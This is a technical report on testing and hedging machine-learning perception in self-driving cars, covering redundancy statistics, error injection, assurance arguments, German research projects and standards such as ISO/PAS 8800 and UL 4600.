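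Heavy snow could break this assumption. Suppose it falls in 1% of hours, and each channel fails only in those hours. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 hours overall, but once in 100 hours of snow. Even if the two fail independently during snow, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million hours. That is 100 times the calculated rate, so c is 100. Testing each channel separately, with the right share of snow, would measure both channels' rates correctly without revealing the problem.

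Separate testing can be useful even when c is high. If developers knew that c was at most 100, they could show that joint failures occur at most once in 100 million hours by showing that each channel fails at most once in 100,000 hours. This takes 300,000 failure-free hours per channel, far fewer than the 300 million needed to test the channels together.

Establishing c is difficult. Running both channels together for 30,000 hours without a joint failure only shows that joint failures are rarer than one in 10,000 hours, which is no better than the limit for a single channel. Developers could instead collect the first channel's failures and check how often the second fails too. To support independence at the required level, they would have to show that this happens in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 failures of the first channel. At one failure per 10,000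 hours, collecting them takes 300 million hours of joint driving, as much as testing the joint failure rate directly.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach almost the same result from the statistical uncertainty of a measured correlation. For a target of one in 100 million hours, their formula gives about 270 million hours even if the true correlation is zero. In their most favourable case, using two independent networks reduces the number of test images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion. The correlation in their own experiments was almost 0.60. Switching to the beta-factor model doesn't help, because developers would have to estimate β from the same rare failures.

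Mobileye expects c to be low mainly because the sensors rely on different physics. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye argues in the 2017 paper that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report phantom ones, so the same kind of error is unlikely to occur in both. The car would also drive more slowly in such conditions. These are good reasons to expect c to be much lower than for two camera networks, but they don't establish its value. They also don't address shared errors with causes unrelated to physics, such as a rare object missing from both channels' training data.

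Developers can shorten the joint test if they know the common causes. If all joint failures happened in snow, testing only in snow would reduce the 300 million hours to 3 million. But developers would first need good reason to believe that no other condition causes joint failures.

### Injecting errors and replaying drives

Engineers can feed false information to the planner and record what the car does, rather than wait for rare errors to occur. The November 2026 version of *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* covers 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction with cross traffic and no traffic lights. Ordinary, slightly noisy perception was used in 8,695 crossings, and one of six kinds of error was added in the other 9,661.

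| Added error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed objects | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift in position | 2.52 times |
| Phantom objects | 2.23 times |
| Delay | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift in position | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Across all six kinds of error, the odds rose to 3.09 times the baseline, and the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The experiment measured the harm that errors cause but did not test a hedge. To test one, engineers would repeat the same errors with the hedge switched on. If missed objects led to a collision in 5% of runs and the hedge halved that rate, engineers would need about 900 runs with the hedge and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

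*The Safety Shell* (2023) used this approach to compare whole architectures, giving one or two of their channels a functional insufficiency in seven tests. Adding a third channel to the Safety Shell clearly improved its ability to keep driving, even though that channel also had limits. A system that only enforced safe distances couldn't keep driving in the two tests where an object stayed in front of the car. Its interventions also required braking at 8 m/s², which the three-channel version needed in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s. Injection can therefore show a hedge's drawbacks as well as its benefits, but it can't show how often the errors occur on real roads, or whether real errors last as long and coincide in the same way as the injected ones.

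Replaying recorded drives tests the actual network on actual sensor data. At BMW, test drivers act out a scene on a track while the car records its sensor data and the true positions of objects. Engineers then run each new software version on the same recordings. The choice of scenes matters, as Werling and colleagues show with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. In 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, only the vehicle's sideways offset and the car's own speed had a clear effect. In 96 runs that covered all combinations of four factors, the vehicle's angle also mattered, and its effect depended on speed. A hedge that passes separate tests at high speed and with an angled vehicle could still fail when the two occur together.

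Mobileye uses replay on a larger scale, checking vehicle and pedestrian detection with data from customers' driver-assistance systems covering billions of miles. But a recording doesn't change in response to the software, so if a new version brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the images that follow no longer match what its cameras would have seen. Replay is therefore better suited to testing networks and monitors than fallback manoeuvres. Werling and colleagues add that recordings from older sensors can't be used to predict how well new ones will perform.

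### Comparing sensors without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers also look for errors by comparing channels. Suppose that camera and lidar both detect the same 9,000 objects over a series of drives, while the camera alone detects another 600 and the lidar alone another 300. If all these objects are real and the misses are independent, the number that both missed is about 600 × 300 / 9,000, or 20. Biologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. But the estimate can't prove that the misses are independent, because it assumes they are, and the three counts would be the same if both channels had missed another 200 pedestrians.

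Comparing sensors works better for finding a faulty one. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) tested this in two scenarios with roadside sensors whose views overlapped. The method tracked how often each sensor missed objects that others reported and how often it reported objects that others didn't. A dirty sensor missed more objects than before. A badly set tracker threshold made the other sensors appear to miss more objects, perhaps because the faulty tracker reported objects that weren't there. A sensor pointing in the wrong direction produced a third pattern. The patterns were clearer where more sensors overlapped. The study covered only these three faults, none of which was an error learned in training.

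### Monitoring the fleet after release

A fleet in service drives far more hours than any test programme, so its record can help show whether a hedge reduces fairly frequent errors. Waymo's cars hit 16 chains, gates and similar barriers in about two years before the company corrected the software. At the same annual distance, about four and a half months without such a collision would show, with roughly 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. For failures as rare as one in 100 million hours, even a large fleet would need years to collect enough evidence, and the software will probably change in the meantime.

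The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the fleet records. If it records only half of them, n hours with no recorded failures give a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. This is a practical concern, as NHTSA has suspected that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

Developers can rarely record everything a car's sensors produce. Aslam and colleagues mention a sensor set that produces about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, and their own design saves data when a monitor raises an alarm. These recordings help developers count false alarms and collect new training scenes, but the car saves nothing if the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm. Developers can estimate how often this happens by also saving a random sample of driving without alarms, although a very rare error would require a very large sample.

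### A small assurance argument

An assurance argument connects test results to a safety claim and makes its assumptions explicit so that reviewers can challenge them. ISO/PAS 8800 has its own rules for these arguments, but a small example with invented numbers shows how one works.

The developers claim that a runtime monitor raises an alarm for at least 90% of the pedestrians within 30 metres whom the camera network misses, early enough for the car to slow down. To test this, they replayed labelled drives and found 300 separate pedestrians whom the network had missed. The monitor raised a timely alarm for 285 of them, or 95%. The true rate is therefore at least 92% with 95% confidence, which supports the claim if the misses in the test occurred in the same mix of conditions as misses on the road.

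A reviewer then notices that almost all the drives were in dry weather. Raindrops on the lens blur the image and may cause the network to miss more people. The monitor may treat these images as familiar if its training data included images taken through a wet lens. Suppose 20% of misses on the road happen with a wet lens, and the monitor catches only half of those but still catches 95% of the rest. It then catches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%, of all misses. The test results are still correct but no longer support the claim, and safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater.

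The developers need wet-lens cases and an estimate of how common they are, which more driving in dry weather wouldn't provide. If wet-lens cases make up 20% of all misses and the monitor catches at least 92% of the other misses, it has to catch at least 82% of the wet-lens misses for the total to reach 90%. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch at least 89 out of 100 separate wet-lens misses. The 92% and 82% limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. If the monitor catches fewer, the developers can improve it, or limit the claim to dry weather and make the car slow down whenever it rains. The second option needs evidence that the rain sensor works.

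This settles only one part of the safety case. The case also needs claims that the car slows down enough after an alarm and that false alarms do not cause more harm than the monitor prevents.

### Whether a residual-risk figure is meaningful

Developers can also use the results to calculate the risk that remains with all hedges in place. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a vehicle partly blocking the lane, and estimated the probability of an injury above a set severity at 5.6 in 100,000. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the risk budget in their example. In the simulation, the car's speed contributed most to the risk, and more precise control would barely have reduced it. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the risk within the budget.

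The figure was useful here for identifying an effective hedge, even though its inputs were illustrative. It would be much weaker as a prediction of injuries. Its margin of error, about 19% either way, covers only the randomness of the simulation, not a missing common cause, a wrong assumption about how often such encounters happen, or a scene that nobody thought to model.

A low failure rate may also not be enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a failure rate at least as good as that of human drivers. Because human statistics include drunk and distracted driving, it also requires developers to eliminate unreasonable risks and to be open about which risks they consider unreasonable. A car that was safer than people on average but regularly failed to detect wheelchair users could meet the failure-rate requirement and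 still pose an unreasonable risk.

Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO 21448 accepts both qualitative and quantitative grounds for tolerating a risk, and a perception hedge needs both. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches known errors or how often a channel fails in ordinary driving. To get from those measurements to a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, they have to reason about the design, such as whether the channels use different physics, whether their training data came from separate sources and whether engineers searched systematically for common causes. If they can only narrow c to between 1 and 100 this way, they should give the calculated rate for the two-channel example as a range, from one joint failure in 100 million hours to one in a million.

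## National projects and standards

A safety case helps a developer win approval only if its assessors accept the methods behind it. Companies, researchers and authorities therefore try to agree on methods in advance. They often develop these methods in publicly funded research projects, then take them to the committees that write standards. Germany is a good place to study this process because many of the same companies and institutes take part in both stages.

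### KI Absicherung

The research project KI Absicherung ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million. The German economics ministry contributed €19.2 million of this, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022). Volkswagen led the 24 partners, which included the carmakers Audi, BMW and Opel; the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF; and several universities and research institutes.

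The partners worked on a single task, detecting pedestrians at urban junctions. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a Volkswagen presentation, lists five kinds of network that they built for it. One kind drew two-dimensional boxes, another drew three-dimensional boxes, and the other three labelled every pixel, outlined each person separately or estimated body posture. The networks learned mainly from computer-generated images, for which the simulation supplies the exact position of every pedestrian.

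In the planned system that Hüger shows, other software prepares the camera image for the network and cleans up the network's output. A monitor runs alongside the network, and a supervisor checks whether the result is plausible.

The partners also compiled a catalogue of safety concerns, which drew on the list by Willers and colleagues and two similar papers. It covered problems with the data, with the networks themselves and with the metrics. They then tried to connect each concern to a test and a countermeasure. For brittleness, the steps were:

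1. Set a requirement. The network has to keep performing well when the image contains disturbances that are realistic for its ODD.
2. Choose a metric, here the network's performance on disturbed images.
3. Apply a countermeasure. One was AugMix, a training method that blends several altered versions of each image.
4. Measure the effect. The team tested AugMix on 14 kinds of disturbance that the network had not met in training.

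The partners developed and evaluated about 80 such mechanisms. Many act only before release, but some are hedges in the sense used here. In *KI Absicherung*, Bär, a participant, lists work on redundant networks with a majority vote. The engineering firm umlaut worked on faster heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. An odd pattern, such as a "pedestrian" detection that depends mainly on the pavement, could then trigger an alarm while the car is driving.

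Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers often disagree about what counts as a good result, so the project gave each mechanism's developer a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". Together they had to produce a metric, a test strategy and a small piece of the safety argument.

Examining individual errors also revealed a pattern that an average detection rate would have hidden. In one analysis, researchers plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against how accurately a network had detected them. The network generally detected larger pedestrians more accurately, but it did badly on some large ones, several of whom were people on bicycles.

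*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (2021) describes how the project combined specifications, data, measures, metrics and risk analysis. The argument starts with a safety goal, such as detecting every relevant pedestrian early enough to brake or steer away. Engineers derive requirements for the network from this goal and support each one with evidence, such as a measured failure rate, a test for a particular weakness, or proof that a measure works in development or on the road.

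How reliable the network must be depends on the hedges around it. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians and the whole system may miss only one in a million, the other sensors and the monitor must catch all but 1 in 50,000 of the pedestrians the network misses. A weak network is therefore acceptable only with extremely good hedges, and developers need evidence for those hedges too.

### What KI Absicherung left unproved

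The project aimed to make the safety of AI-based driving functions provable. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explain that work on the safety argument started from the premise that an AI function is so complex and so dependent on data that it is hard to argue that it is safe without additional measures. The partners worked out an example of how to derive a safety argument from evidence, but they did not claim a complete safety proof for a real pedestrian detector.

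The detectors of the time would have made such a proof difficult. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* states that neither the networks nor the usual ways of evaluating them met normal safety expectations, such as detecting more than 99% of pedestrians. One remedy it suggests is to claim reliable detection only for some pedestrians, for example those between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. This narrower claim is easier to test, but it excludes a child who is 60% hidden behind a parked van. That child is in at least as much danger as the people the claim covers, so the car needs another hedge, such as a lower speed beside parked vehicles.

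Another gap is that the dataset relies heavily on computer-generated images. Gimm and Schicktanz describe it as a prototype for judging whether synthetic data can replace real data, so a good result on it can't be assumed to hold on real roads.

As with redundant channels, separate tests of several mechanisms don't show how well they work together, because they may all prevent the same misses. The project had a work package on combining mechanisms.

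KI Absicherung's clearest achievement was that competing companies agreed on a method. Fraunhofer IAIS, assessing a project in which it took part, calls this an industry consensus. It announced that the results would go to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800 and to ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing and simulation. DIN's *Road vehicles* gives 10 September 2021 as the start of work on ISO/PAS 8800, more than nine months before KI Absicherung ended. The project could therefore have influenced the document, but the dates don't show which clauses, if any, came from it.

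### Safe AI Engineering

The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 and has a budget of €34.5 million. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* puts the public share at €17.2 million. The project again has 24 partners and uses pedestrian detection as its example, but it covers the whole life of the network, including monitoring after release. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists companies such as Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Porsche as partners, alongside TÜV AI.Lab and Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. The involvement of the last two may help with one of the project's aims, which is to give authorities a common basis for approvals.

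The partners apply their methods to three increasingly complex use cases, from static scenes to moving traffic. The order makes sense because a static scene mainly tests whether the network detects a person, while in moving traffic it also matters how long a miss lasts and whether the car still has time to react.

The project scheduled a midterm event for 16 September 2026 at the IAA Transportation trade fair in Hannover. It has also produced papers on how to update a safety argument with new data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a network's reliability separately for each. If the network detects r people in a situation and misses s, the estimated recall, meaning the share of real people it detects, is

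$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of 50%, which matters less as data accumulate. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(r+s+2), which is 1 without any data and approaches 0 with a lot of it. Herd and colleagues tested a YOLO detector on BDD100K, the collection of driving images used in several earlier experiments:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
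|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure. Even if the detector had missed all 22 people there, overall recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. But 22 people are too few for a precise estimate. If they count as independent cases, the true recall in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even 44% is well below the overall figure, so the detector probably does perform worse in fog, but it is unclear by how much. A developer could collect more images in fog or exclude fog from the ODD until they have them.

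The method needs to know which situation the car is in. Suppose a weather classifier wrongly labels 1% of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 28 detected and 15 missed people to the fog data, doubling the estimated recall there to 51%. The reported uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate also looks more certain. Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mostly blur the differences between situations but can have a severe effect on rare ones. Taylor and colleagues found that camera-based weather estimators had trouble recognising fog.

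*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) addresses how a safety argument should change when a network starts failing in service. In its example, a traffic-cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before release, which gives an estimated recall of 95.6% using the formula above. If the detector then fails in 5 of 10 new cases, the estimate drops only to 95.4%, because the old data outweigh the new.

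Herd and Heinemann therefore raise confidence in the claim gradually during periods without violations and lower it at once after a violation. The immediate drop makes the method react faster to a new problem, but its size is a design choice, so the resulting confidence value isn't an estimate of how often the detector fails. In their test in the CARLA simulator, a violation occurs when the detector misses more than a set share of the nearby cones in a frame. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone. On the road, detecting a missed cone would require another sensor or people to label the car's recordings later.

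### How a national mirror committee works

Research results enter an international standard through national committees. DIN, the German standards institute, represents Germany in ISO, where each member has one vote. For most subjects, DIN has a "mirror committee" that follows the corresponding ISO group. The process described by KAN, a German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, and by DIN works roughly like this:

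1. Someone proposes a new standard to the national standards body, which forwards the proposal to ISO.
2. If enough members agree and are willing to help, ISO assigns the project to a technical committee, which passes it to a working group.
3. The mirror committee agrees on a national position and sends experts to represent it in the working group, where they draft the text with experts from other countries.
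4. The national committees comment on the drafts. For European standards, where DIN describes this step in detail, the mirror committee discusses all the comments it receives and submits one consolidated position.
5. The members vote.

The German committee for AI in vehicles is NA 052-00-32-14 AK, "Artificial intelligence for automotive". It is part of NA 052, DIN's committee for road vehicles, and the 32 and 14 in its number match the ISO subcommittee and working group it follows. Working group 14 is responsible for ISO/PAS 8800.

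On 2 June 2026, work began on a companion document about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists it as ISO/AWI TR 25016. "AWI" means that ISO has approved the project, and "TR" stands for technical report, which gives information and examples but sets no requirements.

Suppose a German supplier has read the CUBICS results and wants the report to recommend separate detection rates for fog. It must first persuade the carmakers, suppliers and institutes on the German committee. The German experts must then persuade the working group, where colleagues from other countries may object that they have too few foggy images. The final text might only advise developers to evaluate performance "under relevant conditions". Such compromises make a standard acceptable to many countries, but they can remove the detail that made the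 original method useful.

According to DIN, international standards are voluntary, and countries don't have to adopt them as national standards.

### DIN SPEC 92005 and VDE-AR-E 2842-61

Germany has also published its own guidance, DIN SPEC 92005 (2024), a free 46-page document on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full standard because a consortium writes and approves it without the wider consensus a full standard needs. Fraunhofer IESE, which developed the uncertainty wrapper, provided the deputy chair, according to the institute's *DIN SPEC 92005*.

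The document defines terms, compares methods and sets general technical requirements and recommendations for uncertainty estimates. These bind only developers who choose to follow it or agree to do so in a contract. Its scope is the research, development and use of machine learning in general (AI Standards Hub, 2024). A carmaker can use it to choose and describe a runtime monitor that estimates uncertainty, but still has to decide how uncertain the network must be before the car slows down. The document does not cover redundant channels.

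VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a broader series from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, on developing trustworthy "autonomous/cognitive systems", which include automated vehicles. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the series has a reference life cycle modelled on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Part 4 covers the system and part 5 covers individual technologies. VDE published the current editions of both in July 2025.

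This separation suits perception hedges because deciding whether a vehicle needs a second channel or an independent checker concerns the whole system, while training the network concerns the technology. The series is an application rule that companies use voluntarily, though it is also meant as a possible basis for certification.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) lists the VDE series and the proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards work that considers assurance arguments for AI. It favours arguing in parallel that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and that the probability of a dangerous output is below a numerical target. Under the first argument, a developer might add a monitor because it is affordable and helps, even if nobody can measure its effect precisely. The second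 argument requires that measurement, which must also include the chance that the network is operating outside its intended conditions, because otherwise the system will look safer than it is.

### UL 4600 in the United States

Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, the developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An independent assessor checks whether the argument covers the topics in the standard, including machine learning, perception, redundancy and the detection of faults during operation. The standard doesn't prescribe a sensor, a number of networks or a maximum failure rate.

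The standard presents its topics as long lists of prompts in four grades. A developer who claims to follow it must address every "mandatory" prompt and may depart from a "required" one only if it doesn't fit the product. The developer can omit a "highly recommended" prompt by giving a written reason, and "recommended" prompts are optional. A vehicle with only cameras could therefore conform, but the developer would have to explain in the safety case how the vehicle stays safe when glare affects all of them. A developer who relies on a second network must also address failures that the two networks share.

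UL 4600 also introduced safety performance indicators, which Herd and Heinemann use for their cone detector. An indicator is a measured value with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a monitor catches at least 90% of missed pedestrians, but it catches only 80% in the fleet data, the claim is false and the developer has to respond. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while others give earlier warning, such as a rise in low-confidence detections.

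This approach can keep up with new technology better than a fixed list of components, but it depends heavily on the assessor. An assessor who doesn't know how often networks make the same errors may accept a weak argument for independence, and the standard gives no numerical limit to check it against.

### China, the United Kingdom and Japan

Three other countries have chosen quite different kinds of text:

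| Text | Legal force | Redundancy | Monitoring in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, United States | Voluntary | The safety case must address it | The safety case must address it |
| Ministry opinions of 2021, China | Conditions for market access | No specific requirement | Required |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, United Kingdom | Law | Not specified | Not specified |
| Machine-learning quality guideline, Japan | Voluntary | One possible way to reduce risk | Recommended |

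In China, a standard's prefix shows whether it is mandatory. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, such as GB/T 44721 of 2024, which contains general technical requirements for automated driving systems. "GB" alone marks a mandatory standard, and companies may not make, sell or import products that fail to meet it. China's mandatory standard on the safety of automated driving systems was still a draft at the end of 2025, so it was not yet binding and its requirements could change before adoption.

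Manufacturers already face some conditions, however, under the opinions on market access for connected and automated vehicles that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in 2021. A vehicle with an automated driving function must recognise when the system fails or its operating conditions are no longer met, then reduce the risk and reach a safe state. This requires a form of monitoring and a fallback, but manufacturers can choose the method. Detecting a broken camera or that the vehicle is leaving the motorway is much easier than detecting that an intact network has missed a pedestrian. For such functional insufficiencies, the ministry separately requires processes for the safety of the intended functionality.

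The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act is binding, but it sets goals for the vehicle's behaviour and contains little about its design. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

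Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is watching the road in order to intervene immediately, so a developer can't use an attentive driver as a hedge against missed pedestrians and still call the vehicle self-driving. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to install a second channel or a runtime monitor. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, and a company that withholds or falsifies relevant safety information can commit a crime. Both provisions could help uncover a hedge that doesn't work, but only after cars are in service.

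AIST, a Japanese national research institute, first published the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline in 2020. The guideline is voluntary, applies to all industries and is separate from Japan's binding vehicle rules. Developers first decide what quality the complete product needs, then how much of it the machine-learning component has to provide. They can set a lower requirement for the network if conventional software or another device can limit the harm from a wrong output. This resembles ASIL decomposition but lacks its formal independence rules, so a developer using the guideline for a car would need to take those from ISO 26262.

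The guideline then breaks the network's quality down into properties that developers can work on, such as how well the data cover the relevant situations and how stable the trained model is. Another property is whether quality lasts once the product is in use, and the guideline recommends monitoring and, where necessary, retraining to maintain it. This mainly helps with gradual changes, such as new kinds of scooter on the roads, and doesn't replace a monitor that has to react within a fraction of a second.

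## What the ISO documents require

ISO/PAS 8800 is the main international document on AI in vehicles. Developers who follow it must take sufficient measures against AI errors and argue that the measures work. Like most of the national texts, it doesn't require a particular hedge, such as a second network or a runtime monitor. In 2026, ISO began work on a full standard that may require more.

### Requirements and examples in ISO/PAS 8800

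ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), not a full International Standard. ISO can publish a PAS once the experts in a working group agree, which is quicker than putting a text through votes by the national members. A PAS can remain valid for at most six years, after which ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

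In any ISO document, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An annex labelled "informative" contains only explanations and examples. All eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are informative, so a developer can claim to follow the document without using any of the techniques in them.

ISO explains in the introduction that the requirements are so general because AI has many uses in vehicles and changes quickly. The drafters therefore considered it impossible to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low, and concentrated on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. They also left hazard analysis to the standards for whole vehicles, so the developer has to take a risk target from those standards.

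The requirements closest to hedging are in Clause 10. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates them for the British Standards Institution (BSI). Among other things, developers must:

- justify that the chosen AI technology can meet its safety requirements
- take sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components meet those requirements
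- take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors
- support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures with an argument
- analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its internal parts

Clause 10 allows measures that are architectural, such as a second channel, or that concern development, such as better training data, or a mixture of the two. A developer could therefore rely on better training alone, provided the argument for its effectiveness is convincing. That argument would be very difficult to make for a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, because training leaves some rare errors and no feasible test can show that they are rare enough.

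If the AI system doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for some inputs, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the "encompassing system", the larger system around it. Those engineers can hedge against the weakness by adding a radar channel or reducing the car's speed, which the team training the network usually can't do.

Clause 14 covers measures during operation. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, the manufacturer needs processes for monitoring the AI system in service and responding to unacceptable risks, and must approve any modified AI system again before releasing it. The clause also briefly covers technical safety measures, but much of it concerns work that takes weeks or months, such as collecting field data, re-evaluating the assurance argument and retraining. Zoox needed almost four weeks to release its smoke update. While such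 work is under way, only hedges already in the car, or a decision to restrict or stop its use, can protect people from the error.

Most of the specific hedging techniques are in Annex G, which is about 15 pages long. In the August 2024 draft, architectural redundancy takes up three or four of those pages. Other headings cover out-of-distribution data, confidence calibration, monitoring several scores at once and monitoring a changing environment, but enlarged detections have no heading of their own.

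| Subject | What developers must do | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | Take sufficient measures and argue that the combination works | The measures and the number of channels |
| Known weaknesses | Report them to the engineers of the surrounding system | The hedge those engineers add |
| Operation | Monitor the AI system, respond to unacceptable risks and re-approve changes | The kind of monitor in the car and its detection rate |
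| Redundancy, unfamiliar inputs and calibration | Nothing specific | Whether to use the examples in Annex G |

### The BSI stop-sign example

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the document to a camera network that recognises traffic signs. The example focuses on stop signs and covers one pass through development, from safety requirements to verification.

The starting point is the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, which comes from a hazard analysis at vehicle level. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs the vehicle will probably encounter over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing one sign. They then work out in how many camera frames the network has to detect a sign for the vehicle to respond safely. The distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Hawkins doesn't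 give the numbers behind these steps, but they lead to three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- If there is no stop sign, the network must not report one in more than about 1% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the most plausible reading.)
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

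A car can brake comfortably to a stop within the 80 metres from speeds up to about 58 km/h, assuming a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s².

The 95% requirement applies to frames rather than signs, so a network can meet it and still miss some signs completely. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in under 6 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 170 images in that time. If the network misses 5% of them at random, the car still has more than enough detections. But the network would also meet the requirement if it detected 19 signs perfectly and missed the twentieth in every frame. A requirement for each sign, such as detection in at least ten frames before the car has to brake, would prevent this.

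The limit on false detections also depends on how the system processes the network's output. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate produces a false stop sign every 3.3 seconds on average, so the car can't brake for each one. If the car waits for three detections in a row, and errors are independent, it would make a false stop about once every nine hours. However, an advertising board that looks like a stop sign can mislead the network for many frames in a row. Hawkins suggests that the system could also use the car's GPS position to judge how likely a stop sign is there.

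### One score for three requirements

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single target for training and testing, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This lets developers rank many candidate networks by one number. However, mAP mixes missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another.

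Suppose a network never reports a false sign and places its boxes accurately, but misses 8% of the signs in the test images. Its average precision is about 0.92, so it meets the target of 0.90, although the original requirement allows it to miss only 5%.

Position is an even bigger problem. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away appears about 11 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. If the network draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the predicted and true boxes still have an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.84, well above the common threshold of 0.5. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it places the sign 6.5 metres too close. With this camera, a one-pixel error stays within the 1.2-metre limit only up to about 33 metres.

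Hawkins acknowledges that developers must calculate distances from the images to justify the mAP threshold against all three original requirements, but the example doesn't include these calculations. Developers who use it as a model should therefore also test the three requirements separately, which they can do with existing methods.

### Training data and the haze test

The network also has to reach an mAP of 0.90 in all the conditions the example specifies: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of lighting, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires data for every "viable" combination, which excludes some but still leaves a great many. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, or about 1,200 per kind on average. Even if every image showed a different combination, the dataset couldn't cover all 1,728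 for every kind of sign.

The images come from German roads, but the vehicle is meant for the United Kingdom, so the developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use. They also find that too few images show heavy rain. To fill such gaps, they simulate fog with simple mathematical models and use generative AI to create images with rain and glare. They then check a random sample of the generated images for realism.

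The developers start from a network that an autonomous truck used earlier, train many versions and select one. For verification, they use a separate dataset created by people who didn't work on the network. It has extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign.

In the haze test, developers add more and more artificial haze to the images and measure the selected network's mAP. The mAP stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins doesn't convert this level into metres of visibility or into the four fog levels in the requirements. If heavy fog corresponds to more than 0.5, the network fails the requirement. Another aim was to show that the network recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

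### Passing a weakness to the surrounding system

The developers should report a limit like this to the engineers of the surrounding system. Hawkins mentions that this could lead to renegotiating the requirements so that the system has to work only up to a certain level of fog. The vehicle then needs a way to recognise thicker fog and a plan for what to do in it. It can also slow down earlier. If fog halves the distance at which the network reliably detects signs, from 80 to 40 metres, the speed from which the car can brake comfortably falls from 58 to about 39 km/h.

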